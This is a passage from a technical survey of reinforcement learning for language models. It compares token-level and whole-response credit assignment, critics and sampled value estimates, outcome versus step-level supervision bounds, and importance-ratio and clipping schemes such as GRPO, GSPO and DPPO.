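$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

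If one response out of four is correct, it gets 1.73 and the other three get −0.58. GRPO assigns each response's number to all of its tokens. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts relative to others but doesn't distinguish between tokens. If all responses in a group fail, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from them. In the two-token example, this happens to 32% of groups of four, even though using exact prefix values would still give each first "a" positive credit.

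### The case for one action

Ahmadian and colleagues argue for treating the whole response as one action, partly because training starts from a pretrained language model. Simulated robots usually start from random behavior, so the gradients are very noisy and a critic is worth having despite its bias. A pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so there is less noise to remove.

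To test this, they ran PPO at four settings of $\lambda$ on a dialogue dataset with a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy, affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did not hurt.

They report that basic policy gradients outperform PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate. The table shows the underlying win rates.

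| Method | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient with a learned prefix baseline | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE on whole responses | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |

The prefix-baseline version, which has the 20.3-point lead with the Llama model, still treats each token as an action, so merging the tokens into one action can't explain most of the gap. Both winning methods use the full final reward for every token and don't clip. PPO's responses in the Llama run were also unusually short, averaging 16.5 tokens against 47.2 for REINFORCE, which suggests that something went wrong in this PPO run.

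Comparing the last two rows directly tests the effect of modeling partial responses, and the gaps between them are small. REINFORCE and RLOO also reached higher reward-model scores on held-out prompts than either method that estimates prefix values, and they need one fewer network in memory. RLOO with four samples per prompt had win rates of 77.9%, 43.7% and 64.1%, but it learns from more samples per prompt, so its lead is weak evidence about whether to treat each token or the whole response as the action.

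The $\lambda$ sweep measures only how much to rely on one particular critic, so it doesn't settle whether better prefix values would help. Zhang suggests that a single advantage per response works reasonably well for reasoning up to about 10,000 tokens because few tokens are critical decisions. That fits the calculation with 100 irrelevant tokens, where near-certain choices added little noise.

### Whether the token MDP collapses

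Samineni and colleagues call the token MDP degenerate because its states just list past actions and the final reward is split evenly across tokens. They argue that these two premises also turn GRPO into a form of supervised fine-tuning.

We can keep the first premise and drop the second. In the two-token example, the states are lists of past actions, but exact prefix values still give the tokens of "ab" +0.25 and −0.5, so the first premise doesn't make token-level credit meaningless. If anything, it makes such credit easier to measure, because a program, unlike a robot that has knocked over a glass, can return to any earlier state by feeding the same text back to the model.

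Giving every action the same advantage produces an update with the same form as a bandit's in any environment. This is true even for an agent that calls a search engine, whose problem is not a bandit.

Samineni and colleagues derive the GRPO update for rewards of 0 or 1, without the KL penalty or clipping. All correct responses to a prompt then share one positive advantage, and all incorrect ones share one negative advantage. The update raises the log-probability of the correct responses and lowers that of the incorrect ones, which they call filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. That description is accurate, but the method could equally be called REINFORCE, because it samples from the current policy, scores the samples and weights their log-probabilities by the score. Unlike ordinary supervised fine-tuning, it learns from the model's own wrong answers.

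They compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The table shows accuracy for two sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model.

| Training method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9% | 37.7% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Fine-tuning on correct and incorrect responses | 55.7% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 65.9% |
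| Fine-tuning on correct responses only | 51.7% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning on incorrect responses only | 55.3% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% |

The methods score about the same on GSM8K. The smaller model scored 0.07% before training, and training that only lowered the probability of wrong answers raised its score to 55.3%. Such training seems unlikely to teach arithmetic, so much of the gain probably comes from learning to give answers in a form the checker accepts. Countdown is more informative because GRPO led the fine-tuning method that uses both correct and incorrect responses by 5.5 points on the larger model, though the two matched on the smaller one.

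Neither benchmark tests whether better token-level credit would help, because both methods give all tokens of a response the same credit. PPO, which has a critic, scored 81.9% on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 82.4% for GRPO and 83.7% for the fine-tuning method. As in the dialogue results, an ordinary critic did not improve performance.

Their claim about growing responses rests on the same experiments. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown with GRPO, or fine-tuned it on both correct and incorrect responses, its incorrect responses first became shorter and then much longer. When they fine-tuned it on correct responses only, the lengths stayed about the same. This fits their explanation that the model can dilute the penalty for a wrong answer by writing more. However, that dilution depends on dividing by response length. REINFORCE also gives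 every token the same advantage, but without the division, a longer wrong answer gets a larger total penalty. The division should also make correct answers shorter, yet these grew slightly. Dividing by length is therefore a plausible cause of long wrong answers, but it doesn't fully explain why responses grow.

### Values from sampled continuations

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, take the opposite approach and try to fix PPO's credit assignment. They replace the critic with a direct measurement that relies on the ability to return to any prefix:

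1. The model writes a solution to a math problem, and the program splits it into reasoning steps.
2. At the start of each step, the program feeds the text so far back to the model and samples nine new continuations.
3. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer is the estimated value. If six out of nine do, the value is 0.67.
4. A step's advantage is the change in value from its start to its end, and all its tokens get this number.
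5. PPO updates the policy on the original solution. The additional continuations serve only to estimate values.

The estimate is unbiased for any number of continuations, including one. The method measures credit per step rather than per token because sampling nine continuations at every token would take too much compute.

To evaluate PPO's critic, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations at each step and treated the average reward as the true value. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that value. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, the critic's accuracy rose to 65% over training, while the accuracy of the nine-sample estimates stayed between 70% and 90%. This measure makes the sampling method look somewhat better than it is. If the true value is 0.5, nine samples cannot give an estimate within 0.05, because the nearest possible estimates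 are 4/9 and 5/9. The high accuracy must come largely from steps where the outcome was nearly certain, which fits their finding that most steps hardly change the chance of success.

Ranking possible next steps is a better test of credit assignment than explained variance, the standard measure of a critic's quality. In one experiment, five next steps were sampled from the same prefix to check whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than chance, even though its explained variance was 0.7 to 0.9, high enough to make it look well trained. A critic can score this high just by recognizing which problems are hard. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 0.4 between problems and 0.1 between alternative next steps. A critic that predicts values only from each problem's difficulty explains 94% of the variance but cannot rank the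 steps.

VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models and both math datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and RLOO, with a larger lead on the harder dataset. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates. Each update took up to twice as long, so it reached that accuracy 1.5 times faster overall. With the 1.1-billion-parameter model, it needed 9 times fewer updates, each took up to 5 times as long, and it was 3 times faster overall. The two methods differ only in how they estimate values, so the comparison with PPO is strong evidence that better credit assignment helps on these tasks.

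The method is harder to apply to agents because feeding a transcript back to the model restores what it has read but does not restore, for example, a file it has deleted. Zhang adds that even for plain text, feeding a prefix back in may not exactly reproduce the model's original internal state, and recommends measuring the resulting noise by repeating identical branches.

### A critic that reads other responses

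Sampling at every step takes a lot of compute, and an accurate critic would make it unnecessary. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* that an ordinary critic has too little information, because it must infer both the correct answer and the policy's likely continuation from the prefix alone. Their critic also takes as input up to 31 other responses to the same problem, each labeled with its reward. The policy doesn't receive these responses, so this doesn't change how the finished model runs.

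However, if a critic's input includes both the response it is evaluating and that response's reward, it can simply output the reward. The final reward minus the critic's estimate is then 0 at every token, and the policy learns nothing. Any additional information given to the critic must therefore be independent of the next token, given the prefix. Other responses to the same prompt meet this condition because the model samples them separately.

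The other responses cut the critic's average error from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of a response and from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle third. Manvi and colleagues then used both kinds of critic to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 of its own solutions. The benchmarks were math competitions and a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Training method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
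|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 72.4% | 45.6% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 79.6% | 58.1% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 17.3% | 78.9% | 55.1% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0$ | 11.5% | 71.5% | 47.8% |
| PPO, in-context critic, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 16.6% | 79.8% | 57.4% |
| PPO, in-context critic, $\lambda = 0$ | 29.3% | 84.7% | 70.3% |

With the ordinary critic, lowering $\lambda$ to 0 ruined training, as it did in the sweep by Ahmadian and colleagues. With the in-context critic, the same change produced the best results in the table. The comparison with GRPO is less fair, because the critic had already trained on a large set of older responses that GRPO did not use. But both critics had this advantage, so it can't explain the difference between them.

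Manvi and colleagues attribute the weak result at $\lambda = 0.99$ to the final reward dominating. This seems incomplete for long solutions, since the final reward's weight for a token 1,000 tokens before the end is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. A token early in a solution of several thousand tokens gets credit for roughly the change in value over the next hundred tokens. The problem may be that this spreads the credit for one decisive token over its neighbors.

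The table suggests that the failures of learned critics are mainly evidence against the estimator, not the token-level formulation. All four PPO rows use the same states, actions and rewards and differ only in the critic's input and $\lambda$, but on every benchmark their results range from well below GRPO to well above it. Poor results from PPO's critic therefore don't show that tokens are the wrong actions.

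But the token-level formulation is part of why estimation is hard, because the tree of prefixes forces a critic to rely on generalization. Good estimates also require either nine continuations per step or dozens of scored responses and a critic that can take them all as input. If a task has short responses and few real decisions, a developer may reasonably decide that the bandit formulation is good enough. The evidence for the in-context critic comes from one small model, only on math, with the critic held fixed while the policy trained.

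Researchers still pursue both directions. *SPPO* returns to the response bandit and estimates only the value of the prompt. *TPPO* (2026) tries to train better prefix critics without additional labels or samples, and cites another method that treats value prediction as classification.

### Different definitions of credit

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers up to July 2026, which define credit in different ways. RED, for example, uses the internals of an existing reward model to estimate how much each token contributed to the model's score. SPRO removes one step of a solution and measures how far the chance of success falls. SCAR uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added.

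The two-token example shows that these are different quantities. Suppose the response is again "ab", and a random token replaces any missing one. Judged by removal, "a" gets 0, because any response that ends in "b" fails, and "b" gets −0.5. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the tokens can be added. Adding "a" first raises the expected reward by 0.25, and adding it after "b" changes nothing, so "a" gets 0.125. The same averaging gives "b" −0.375. By comparison, the advantages were 0.25 for "a" and −0.5 for "b".

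Shapley values always add up to the response's total advantage, but using them as weights in the policy gradient makes the expected update wrong. It moves the second token towards "a" even after a first "b", where the second token makes no difference. This happens because the Shapley value also includes the case where the second token is added before the first, an order in which the policy never writes. A credit measure can therefore describe each token's contribution fairly and still give a biased training signal. Such a measure may be useful anyway if it reduces noise enough, but experiments have to show that it does.

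### Whether step-by-step supervision makes learning easier

Developers can pay people to judge each step of a solution instead of estimating credit. This is called process supervision, while outcome supervision scores only the result. Step labels are expensive, so it matters how much they help in principle.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data in the horizon. Their learner has $n$ recorded episodes with only the total reward of each. It fits a model $\hat r$ that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the recorded totals, and then trains as if these were the true step rewards. For any policy $\pi$, the model's estimate of the expected total reward is off by at most a constant times

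$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $H$ is the horizon and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of reward models under consideration. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ is more likely than the recorded policy to reach any particular state and take any particular action there.

Totals are enough even though an overestimate at one step can hide an underestimate at another. The proof relies on different routes passing through the same state. Suppose robots reach a doorway by two routes and leave it by two others, and the model gets the total right for all four combinations. Its error must then be the same on both routes in, and equal and opposite on both routes out. These errors cancel however the routes are combined, so the model's total will still be correct for a new policy that mixes them differently.

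The theorem assumes that:

- the true step rewards add up to the recorded total,
- one of the candidate reward models is exactly right, and
- the recorded episodes cover the states and actions that matter.

The last assumption is the difficult one for text. In the token MDP, different token sequences never lead to the same state, and the final state contains the whole response. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO that covering states and actions then essentially means covering whole trajectories. If the new policy gives each of 100 tokens 1.1 times its old probability, $C$ is about 13,800. The comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, because learning from step rewards depends on the same coefficient. But for tokens, $C$ can no longer be exponentially smaller than the coefficient for whole trajectories, which is the theorem's main attraction.

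Process supervision in the theorem also differs from the step labels people give. In the theorem, it reveals the true reward of each step. If a checker scores only the final answer, those rewards are 0 until the end, so revealing them adds nothing. A person who marks a step as good or bad is giving something closer to a judgment about whether the solution is still on track.

Jia and colleagues show that the form of this judgment matters. If each step's reward is its advantage under some fixed policy, the best response stays the same, because the advantages add up to the original reward minus a constant. If the reward is instead the value of the new prefix, the best response can change. Suppose "aa" and "ab" both earn 0.9, "ba" earns 1 and "bb" earns 0. Under a random policy, the prefix "a" has a value of 0.9 and "b" has a value of 0.5. The values add up to 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for "aa" and 0.5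 + 1 = 1.5 for "ba", so the wrong response scores higher. The advantages add up to 0.2 for "aa" and 0.3 for "ba", which keeps "ba" the best response.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) find that learning from outcome labels instead of step rewards adds one factor of the horizon, $H$, to the number of episodes needed. Their method needs on the order of $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, and they prove that no method can improve on the power of $H$. The extra factor remains even with two actions and deterministic transitions, so it comes from compressing many rewards into one label.

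Learning from outcomes alone can be much harder when the outcome is not a sum of per-step rewards. Ren and Xie prove that it may take on the order of $2^H$ episodes, even with good coverage, when a solution succeeds only if all $H$ steps are right, as in a proof. This is because a failure doesn't show which step was wrong. For 20 steps, $2^H$ is about a million. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds an exponential gap between outcome and per-step feedback for learners that collect their own data.

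Ren and Xie's result doesn't carry over directly to a single prompt in the token MDP. If the recordings for that prompt covered the best policy well, they would already contain the correct response fairly often, and the learner could copy it. The same difficulty appears as poor coverage instead. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half of the time solves the problem about once in a million attempts. With a label on each step, it could find the right continuation in about two tries per step. But a model that gets each step right 95% of the time already succeeds in 36% of its attempts, so outcome labels provide plenty of signal.

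## Correcting for outdated samples by token or by sequence

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current policy, but training often uses responses sampled from a slightly different policy. Weighting the samples with importance ratios corrects for the difference. These ratios can cover single tokens, whole responses or something in between, and the choice changes the expected update, unlike in on-policy training.

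### Where the mismatch comes from

A model generates a long response one token at a time, and adding hardware doesn't speed this up (Zheng et al., December 2025). Developers instead use the hardware to sample many responses at once, then split them into mini-batches and update the model after each one. By the last mini-batch, the current policy differs from the one that generated the responses. In asynchronous systems, some machines generate responses while others train the model, so a single response can contain tokens from several versions of the model.

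Even with identical parameters, the program that writes the responses (the inference engine) and the program that computes the gradients (the training engine) assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The two often store numbers with different precision and add them in different orders, and the order affects the result because computers round after each addition.

Importance sampling corrects for both kinds of mismatch. If $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the responses and $\pi$ the current one, then for any quantity $f$

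$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[f(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, f(y)\Big], \qquad \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each response is weighted by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, so a response that the current policy would write twice as often counts twice. By the chain rule, this ratio is exactly the product of the response's token ratios $r_t$. The token ratios take little computation because the text already exists, so the training engine can process all its tokens in one pass.

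### Four ways to weight a response

Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and the current policy gives each of them 1.001 times its old probability. The exact ratio for the whole response is $1.001^{1000}$, or about 2.72. The first-order approximation adds the token changes instead of multiplying the ratios, which gives 1 + 1,000 × 0.001 = 2. The geometric mean of the token ratios is 1.001.

The exact correction multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability by 2.72. Correcting with token ratios or their geometric mean multiplies it by only 1.001, so both methods are biased and give this response far too little weight.

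The exact ratio has no bias, but its variance can be very large. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the product of $T$ independent token ratios, each with variance $v$, has variance $(1+v)^T - 1$. If $v = 0.001$, so that token ratios typically differ from 1 by about 3%, the variance is 1.7 for 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. In the longer case, a few responses with huge ratios dominate the update. According to *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), this is why developers use single-token ratios instead. Making the policy change less as responses get longer may not be enough to control the variance. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) finds that the product can still grow exponentially in $\sqrt{T}$ when the logarithms of the token ratios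 shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

The two-token example, in which only "aa" earns a reward, shows where the bias comes from. Suppose the old policy is uniform, while the current one starts with "a" with probability 0.8 and follows it with another "a" with probability 0.9, so the token ratios of "aa" are 1.6 and 1.8. The table gives the expected gradients, without a baseline or division by length, for $u$ (the parameter of the first token) and $v$ (the parameter of the token after "a").

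| Ratio | Weight of first token | Weight of second token | Gradient for $u$ | Gradient for $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response (exact) | 2.88 | 2.88 | 0.144 | 0.072 |
| Single token | 1.60 | 1.80 | 0.080 | 0.045 |
| Product up to the token | 1.60 | 2.88 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| Geometric mean | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.085 | 0.042 |

With single-token ratios, the gradient for $u$ is too small because the old policy writes a second "a" after the first only 50% of the time, while the current policy does so 90% of the time. The gradient for $v$ is too small because the old policy reaches the prefix "a" only 50% of the time, while the current policy reaches it 80% of the time. A token ratio thus corrects for the choice made at a prefix, but not for how often the policy reaches that prefix or what it writes afterwards.

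*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* explains that token ratios are still unbiased for a different, surrogate objective. This objective adds up, over every position, the gain from sampling that token from the current policy and all the others from the old policy.

### Clipping tokens and clipping responses

PPO and GRPO apply a ratio to each token and limit its influence by clipping. For a token with advantage $A$, they maximize

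$$\min\big(r_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where the clip function moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end. If the advantage is positive, the token stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$. If it is negative, this happens once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. There is no upper limit for a negative advantage, so a token with a ratio of 900 keeps its full weight.

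In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula once per response, using the geometric mean of its token ratios. They argue that because the reward applies to a whole response, the correction should too. They also object that each token ratio uses only one sample from its next-token distribution, whereas importance sampling needs an average over many.

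The second objection is weak because each response is also a single sample, and both approaches average over the batch. The first objection doesn't establish an error either, since a response-level reward with token-level updates gives exactly the right gradient when the samples are fresh. The problem with old samples is that token ratios leave the rest of the response uncorrected. The geometric mean doesn't correct it either, as the table shows. Zheng and colleagues take the root to reduce variance and keep responses of different lengths on one scale, but this gives up the exact correction.

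The more important difference may be in what the methods clip. Zheng and colleagues' experiments allowed token ratios from 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO, but response ratios only from 0.9997 to 1.0004 for GSPO. If the 1,000-token response above has a positive advantage, GRPO keeps every token, because 1.001 is well inside its range, while GSPO drops the entire response. GSPO would also drop a response in which one token had a ratio of 3 and the other 999 had not changed, whereas GRPO would clip only the one token. But GSPO allows more total change in longer responses. At a geometric mean of 1.0004, a 1,000-token response has become 1.5 times as likely and a 10,000-token response 55 times as likely.

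Clipping can also cause a baseline to bias the gradient estimate, because the weighted score function may no longer average to zero. In the two-token example, the ratios for the first token are 1.6 for "a" and 0.4 for "b". Clipping these directly to 1.2 and 0.8 makes the weighted score function for $u$ average −0.2 instead of 0, so subtracting a baseline of 0.25 shifts the gradient by 0.05. The remedy in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* is to subtract the average of the weighted score function as well.

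### Why expert routing makes token ratios unreliable

Zheng and colleagues tested GSPO on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Many layers of such a model contain small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Each expert is either used or left out, so a tiny change in the router's scores can swap one expert for another and abruptly change the token's probability. After a single update, about 10% of the experts the model used for the same response were different.

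*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which one engine gives a token a probability of 0.9 and another gives the same token 0.001. The token ratio is about 900 or about 1/900, depending on which engine wrote the text. If it is 900 and the advantage is negative, GRPO applies the full weight of 900 to that token. In a response of 1,000 tokens whose other ratios are all 1, the geometric mean would be only 1.007, so the jump would barely change GSPO's weight.

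GRPO trained the 30-billion-parameter model successfully only with Routing Replay, in which the training engine reuses the experts activated under the old policy. GSPO trained successfully without it and scored higher on math and programming benchmarks for the same compute, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. But the methods differed in both their ratios and their clipping, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio.

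### The token objective as an approximation

Five months later, a paper from the same team at Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, defended the token objective. The December paper writes each token ratio as $1 + \delta_t$ and expands the product:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t) = 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t + \sum_{s<t} \delta_s \delta_t + \dots$$

If the two policies are close enough that every term after the first sum can be ignored, the gradient of the exact objective becomes the gradient of the token objective. The unit of correction then doesn't have to match the unit of reward.

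The two policies have to be close over the whole response, not just at each token. In the example with 1,000 ratios of 1.001, each pair of tokens contributes one millionth, but the 499,500 pairs add about 0.5. With the higher-order terms, they make up the 0.72 that the approximation leaves out of the exact product, 2.72. In real responses, some ratios are above 1 and others below, so much of this error cancels, but it isn't guaranteed to.

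To test the theory, the team again trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, this time on 4,096 math problems. They deliberately made the mismatch large by running the inference engine in 8-bit precision and the training engine in 16-bit. When they made only one update per batch, so that the engines were the only source of mismatch, REINFORCE with token ratios was the most stable method and scored highest. Training soon collapsed without the ratios, and adding Routing Replay brought no gain.

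They then split each batch into two, four or eight mini-batches. Stable training now required both clipping and Routing Replay. With two mini-batches, replaying the experts chosen by the training engine worked better. With four or eight, replaying those chosen by the inference engine worked better. A likely reason is that replay makes the ratios more reliable but also trains the model with experts it might not otherwise use, so it helps overall only when the mismatch is large.

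These runs show that token ratios can work on the kind of model for which the team had introduced GSPO, but not that they are better, because the team left clipping by response to future work.

### Cumulative ratios

Zhang and colleagues weight each token by the product of the ratios up to and including that token. This corrects for how often the policy reaches each prefix. The product leaves out later ratios because they average 1 given the prefix and would add variance. In the 1,000-token example, the weight starts at 1.001, reaches 1.65 at token 500 and ends at 2.72.

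They prove that the resulting gradient is unbiased, but the proof assumes an advantage that depends only on the prefix and the current token. Like GRPO, however, their algorithm gives every token the final reward relative to the group. That reward depends on later tokens, which were sampled from the old policy. In the two-token table, the cumulative ratio therefore gives the correct gradient for $v$ but is no better than the token ratio for $u$. To get an unbiased gradient, the method would need reliable prefix values for the current policy.

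The logarithm of a cumulative ratio typically grows with the square root of the position, so a fixed clipping range affects late tokens most. In their runs, the fixed range clipped up to 20% of late tokens and almost no early ones. They widen the range to match this growth, from 0.975–1.05 at the first token to 0.78–1.65 at token 100. This kept the share of clipped tokens between 5% and 10% throughout.

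The experiments used math problems that the model could use Python code to solve. The cumulative method had the highest average score for both model sizes. On the 14-billion-parameter model, however, the version with a fixed clipping range scored 55.7%, compared with 55.5% for GSPO. Widening the range raised the score to 58.8%, and about three quarters of that gain came from one benchmark. For this model, the clipping rule seems to have mattered more than the ratio.

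Two other papers compare GRPO and GSPO directly. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (Min, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes mixing the two kinds of ratio, and *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) changes how GSPO treats length. The table shows average accuracy on each paper's benchmarks.

| Experiment | GRPO | GSPO | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
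| Zhang and colleagues, 4B | 43.2% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 14B | 54.6% | 55.5% | 58.8% |
| Min and colleagues, 1.7B | 39.7% | 39.3% | 44.3% |
| Min and colleagues, 4B | 53.1% | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Min and colleagues, 30B mixture of experts | 54.8% | 55.4% | 59.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, 7B, with images | 44.0% | 43.6% | 45.6% |

GRPO and GSPO score within a point of each other in five of the six comparisons, so neither token-level nor sequence-level correction has a clear advantage. Every proposed method beats both, but researchers usually tune their own method most carefully, and the table shows the better of two versions of Min and colleagues' method.

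In the mixing method, the sequence-level ratio also has little influence of its own, because the geometric mean for a long response usually stays close to 1. Min and colleagues clip both kinds of ratio at roughly 0.8 and 1.28, a range that this mean will rarely leave. Averaging it with a token ratio of 1.2 gives about 1.1, so much of the benefit may come from pulling extreme token ratios towards 1. Their results for CISPO, which caps the token ratios but never removes a token from the update, also suggest that extreme ratios are a particular problem for mixtures of experts. CISPO was the best of the four existing methods on the two smaller models and the worst on the 30-billion-parameter one.

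### What the theory guarantees for long responses

Trust-region theory concerns how far the policy can move before an improvement in the surrogate objective no longer implies a real one. In the two-token example, the surrogate estimate of the increase in expected reward from the old policy to the current one is 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.35, while the true increase is 0.72 − 0.25 = 0.47. The surrogate omits the effect of changing both tokens together, which is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for this error for sequences of any length.

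The classical bound on the error grows with the square of the sequence length, for much the same reason as in behavioral cloning. The later a token comes, the more its prefix may differ from what the current policy would have generated, and the bound adds up these differences over all tokens. Li and colleagues calculate the bound for 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 between the two policies at every prefix. It allows an error as large as 1,677, although the reward is never more than 1.

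They prove tighter bounds, some of which grow only in proportion to length if the divergence over the whole response stays fixed. In the same example, with a small total divergence, the best bound is 4.1. They call this "non-vacuous", but it is more than four times the largest possible reward of 1. If the divergences stayed the same, the bound would fall below 1 only for responses shorter than about 1,000 tokens.

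All of these bounds depend on the largest divergence at any prefix. Clipping a token removes its gradient but doesn't bring the two policies closer, so Li and colleagues discard the whole response if the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. They acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the divergence is below the threshold at every prefix the policy could reach, in which case the method would discard no responses. So in practice the method is useful as a warning and as protection against destructive updates. It also discards long responses more often. If each token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, the method discards about 10% of responses with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000.

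Qi and colleagues still treat each token as a decision but replace PPO's ratio test. Their method, DPPO, directly measures the change in a token's probability, whereas PPO uses the ratio of the new probability to the old. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although the probability has risen by only about one percentage point. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO does not clip it, although the probability has fallen by 19 percentage points.

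In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Training collapsed when token ratios were used without clipping. To prevent this, it was enough to block updates that made a token less likely after its probability had already dropped by more than 0.5, which were at most 0.5% of all updates. This is strong evidence that training can be kept stable without discarding whole responses.

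The algorithm from Qwen's December paper also collapsed in this test. It clips by comparing the current policy with probabilities that the training engine recomputes, rather than those the inference engine used. When Qi and colleagues made DPPO clip against the recomputed probabilities, it collapsed too. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DPPO without Routing Replay outperformed the competing methods with it, so replay isn't always necessary for token-level training.

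*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines both levels by weighting each token by its own ratio and discarding a response if the average divergence over its tokens is too high. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that could run Python code, the method averaged 67.1% on three math benchmarks after 800 updates, compared with 60.3% for GRPO. It scored higher even though its samples were about eight updates old and GRPO's only about one. But it also used a different baseline and one response per prompt instead of four, so the gain can't be attributed to the ratios alone. A version that discarded nothing scored within 2.5 points of the others after 1,000 updates. Discarding responses showed a benefit only in a much longer run, where accuracy without it stopped improving after about 4,000 updates.

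### Dividing by length

GSPO's objective doesn't contain GRPO's division by response length, but the same factor appears in its gradient:

$$\nabla \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big)^{1/T} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big)^{1/T} \cdot \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

As with GRPO, the model therefore has an incentive to make right answers shorter and wrong answers longer.

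Liu and colleagues argue that these incentives roughly balance in GRPO but not in GSPO, where clipping removes more wrong responses than right ones, so the pressure towards short answers dominates. In one of their runs, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GSPO on questions about images wrote shorter and shorter responses, while GRPO made them longer. Adding harder math problems to the training data also stopped the decline in length, so the loss function was not the only cause.

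Their remedy is to multiply GSPO's objective by the response length, which cancels the factor. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, this raised accuracy from 76.7% to 83.6% on one math competition and from 59.2% to 76.3% on another. Responses grew from about 6,800 to 11,000 tokens. GSPO had improved the second score by only two points over the original model, so the GSPO run may have been unusually weak. In Qwen's December experiments, dividing by length also lowered performance, although training remained stable.

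Hu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They subtract the average reward of a whole batch of different prompts. Suppose a batch contains a right answer of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 300, with advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. Without division by length, their total weights are +50 and −150, so the negative updates outweigh the positive ones. Dividing by length makes the weights +0.5 and −0.5. When they averaged over all tokens in the batch instead of within each response, 45.3% of responses reached the length limit within 150 updates.

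In on-policy training, this imbalance doesn't bias the expected gradient, so their argument is about stability. It also applies less to methods that compare responses to the same prompt, because those responses tend to have similar lengths and their weights nearly cancel. This may explain the disagreement, since the Qwen team and Liu and colleagues both used such comparisons. A developer who averages rewards across prompts may have to accept a slightly different objective to keep training stable.

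## Direct preference methods under both formulations

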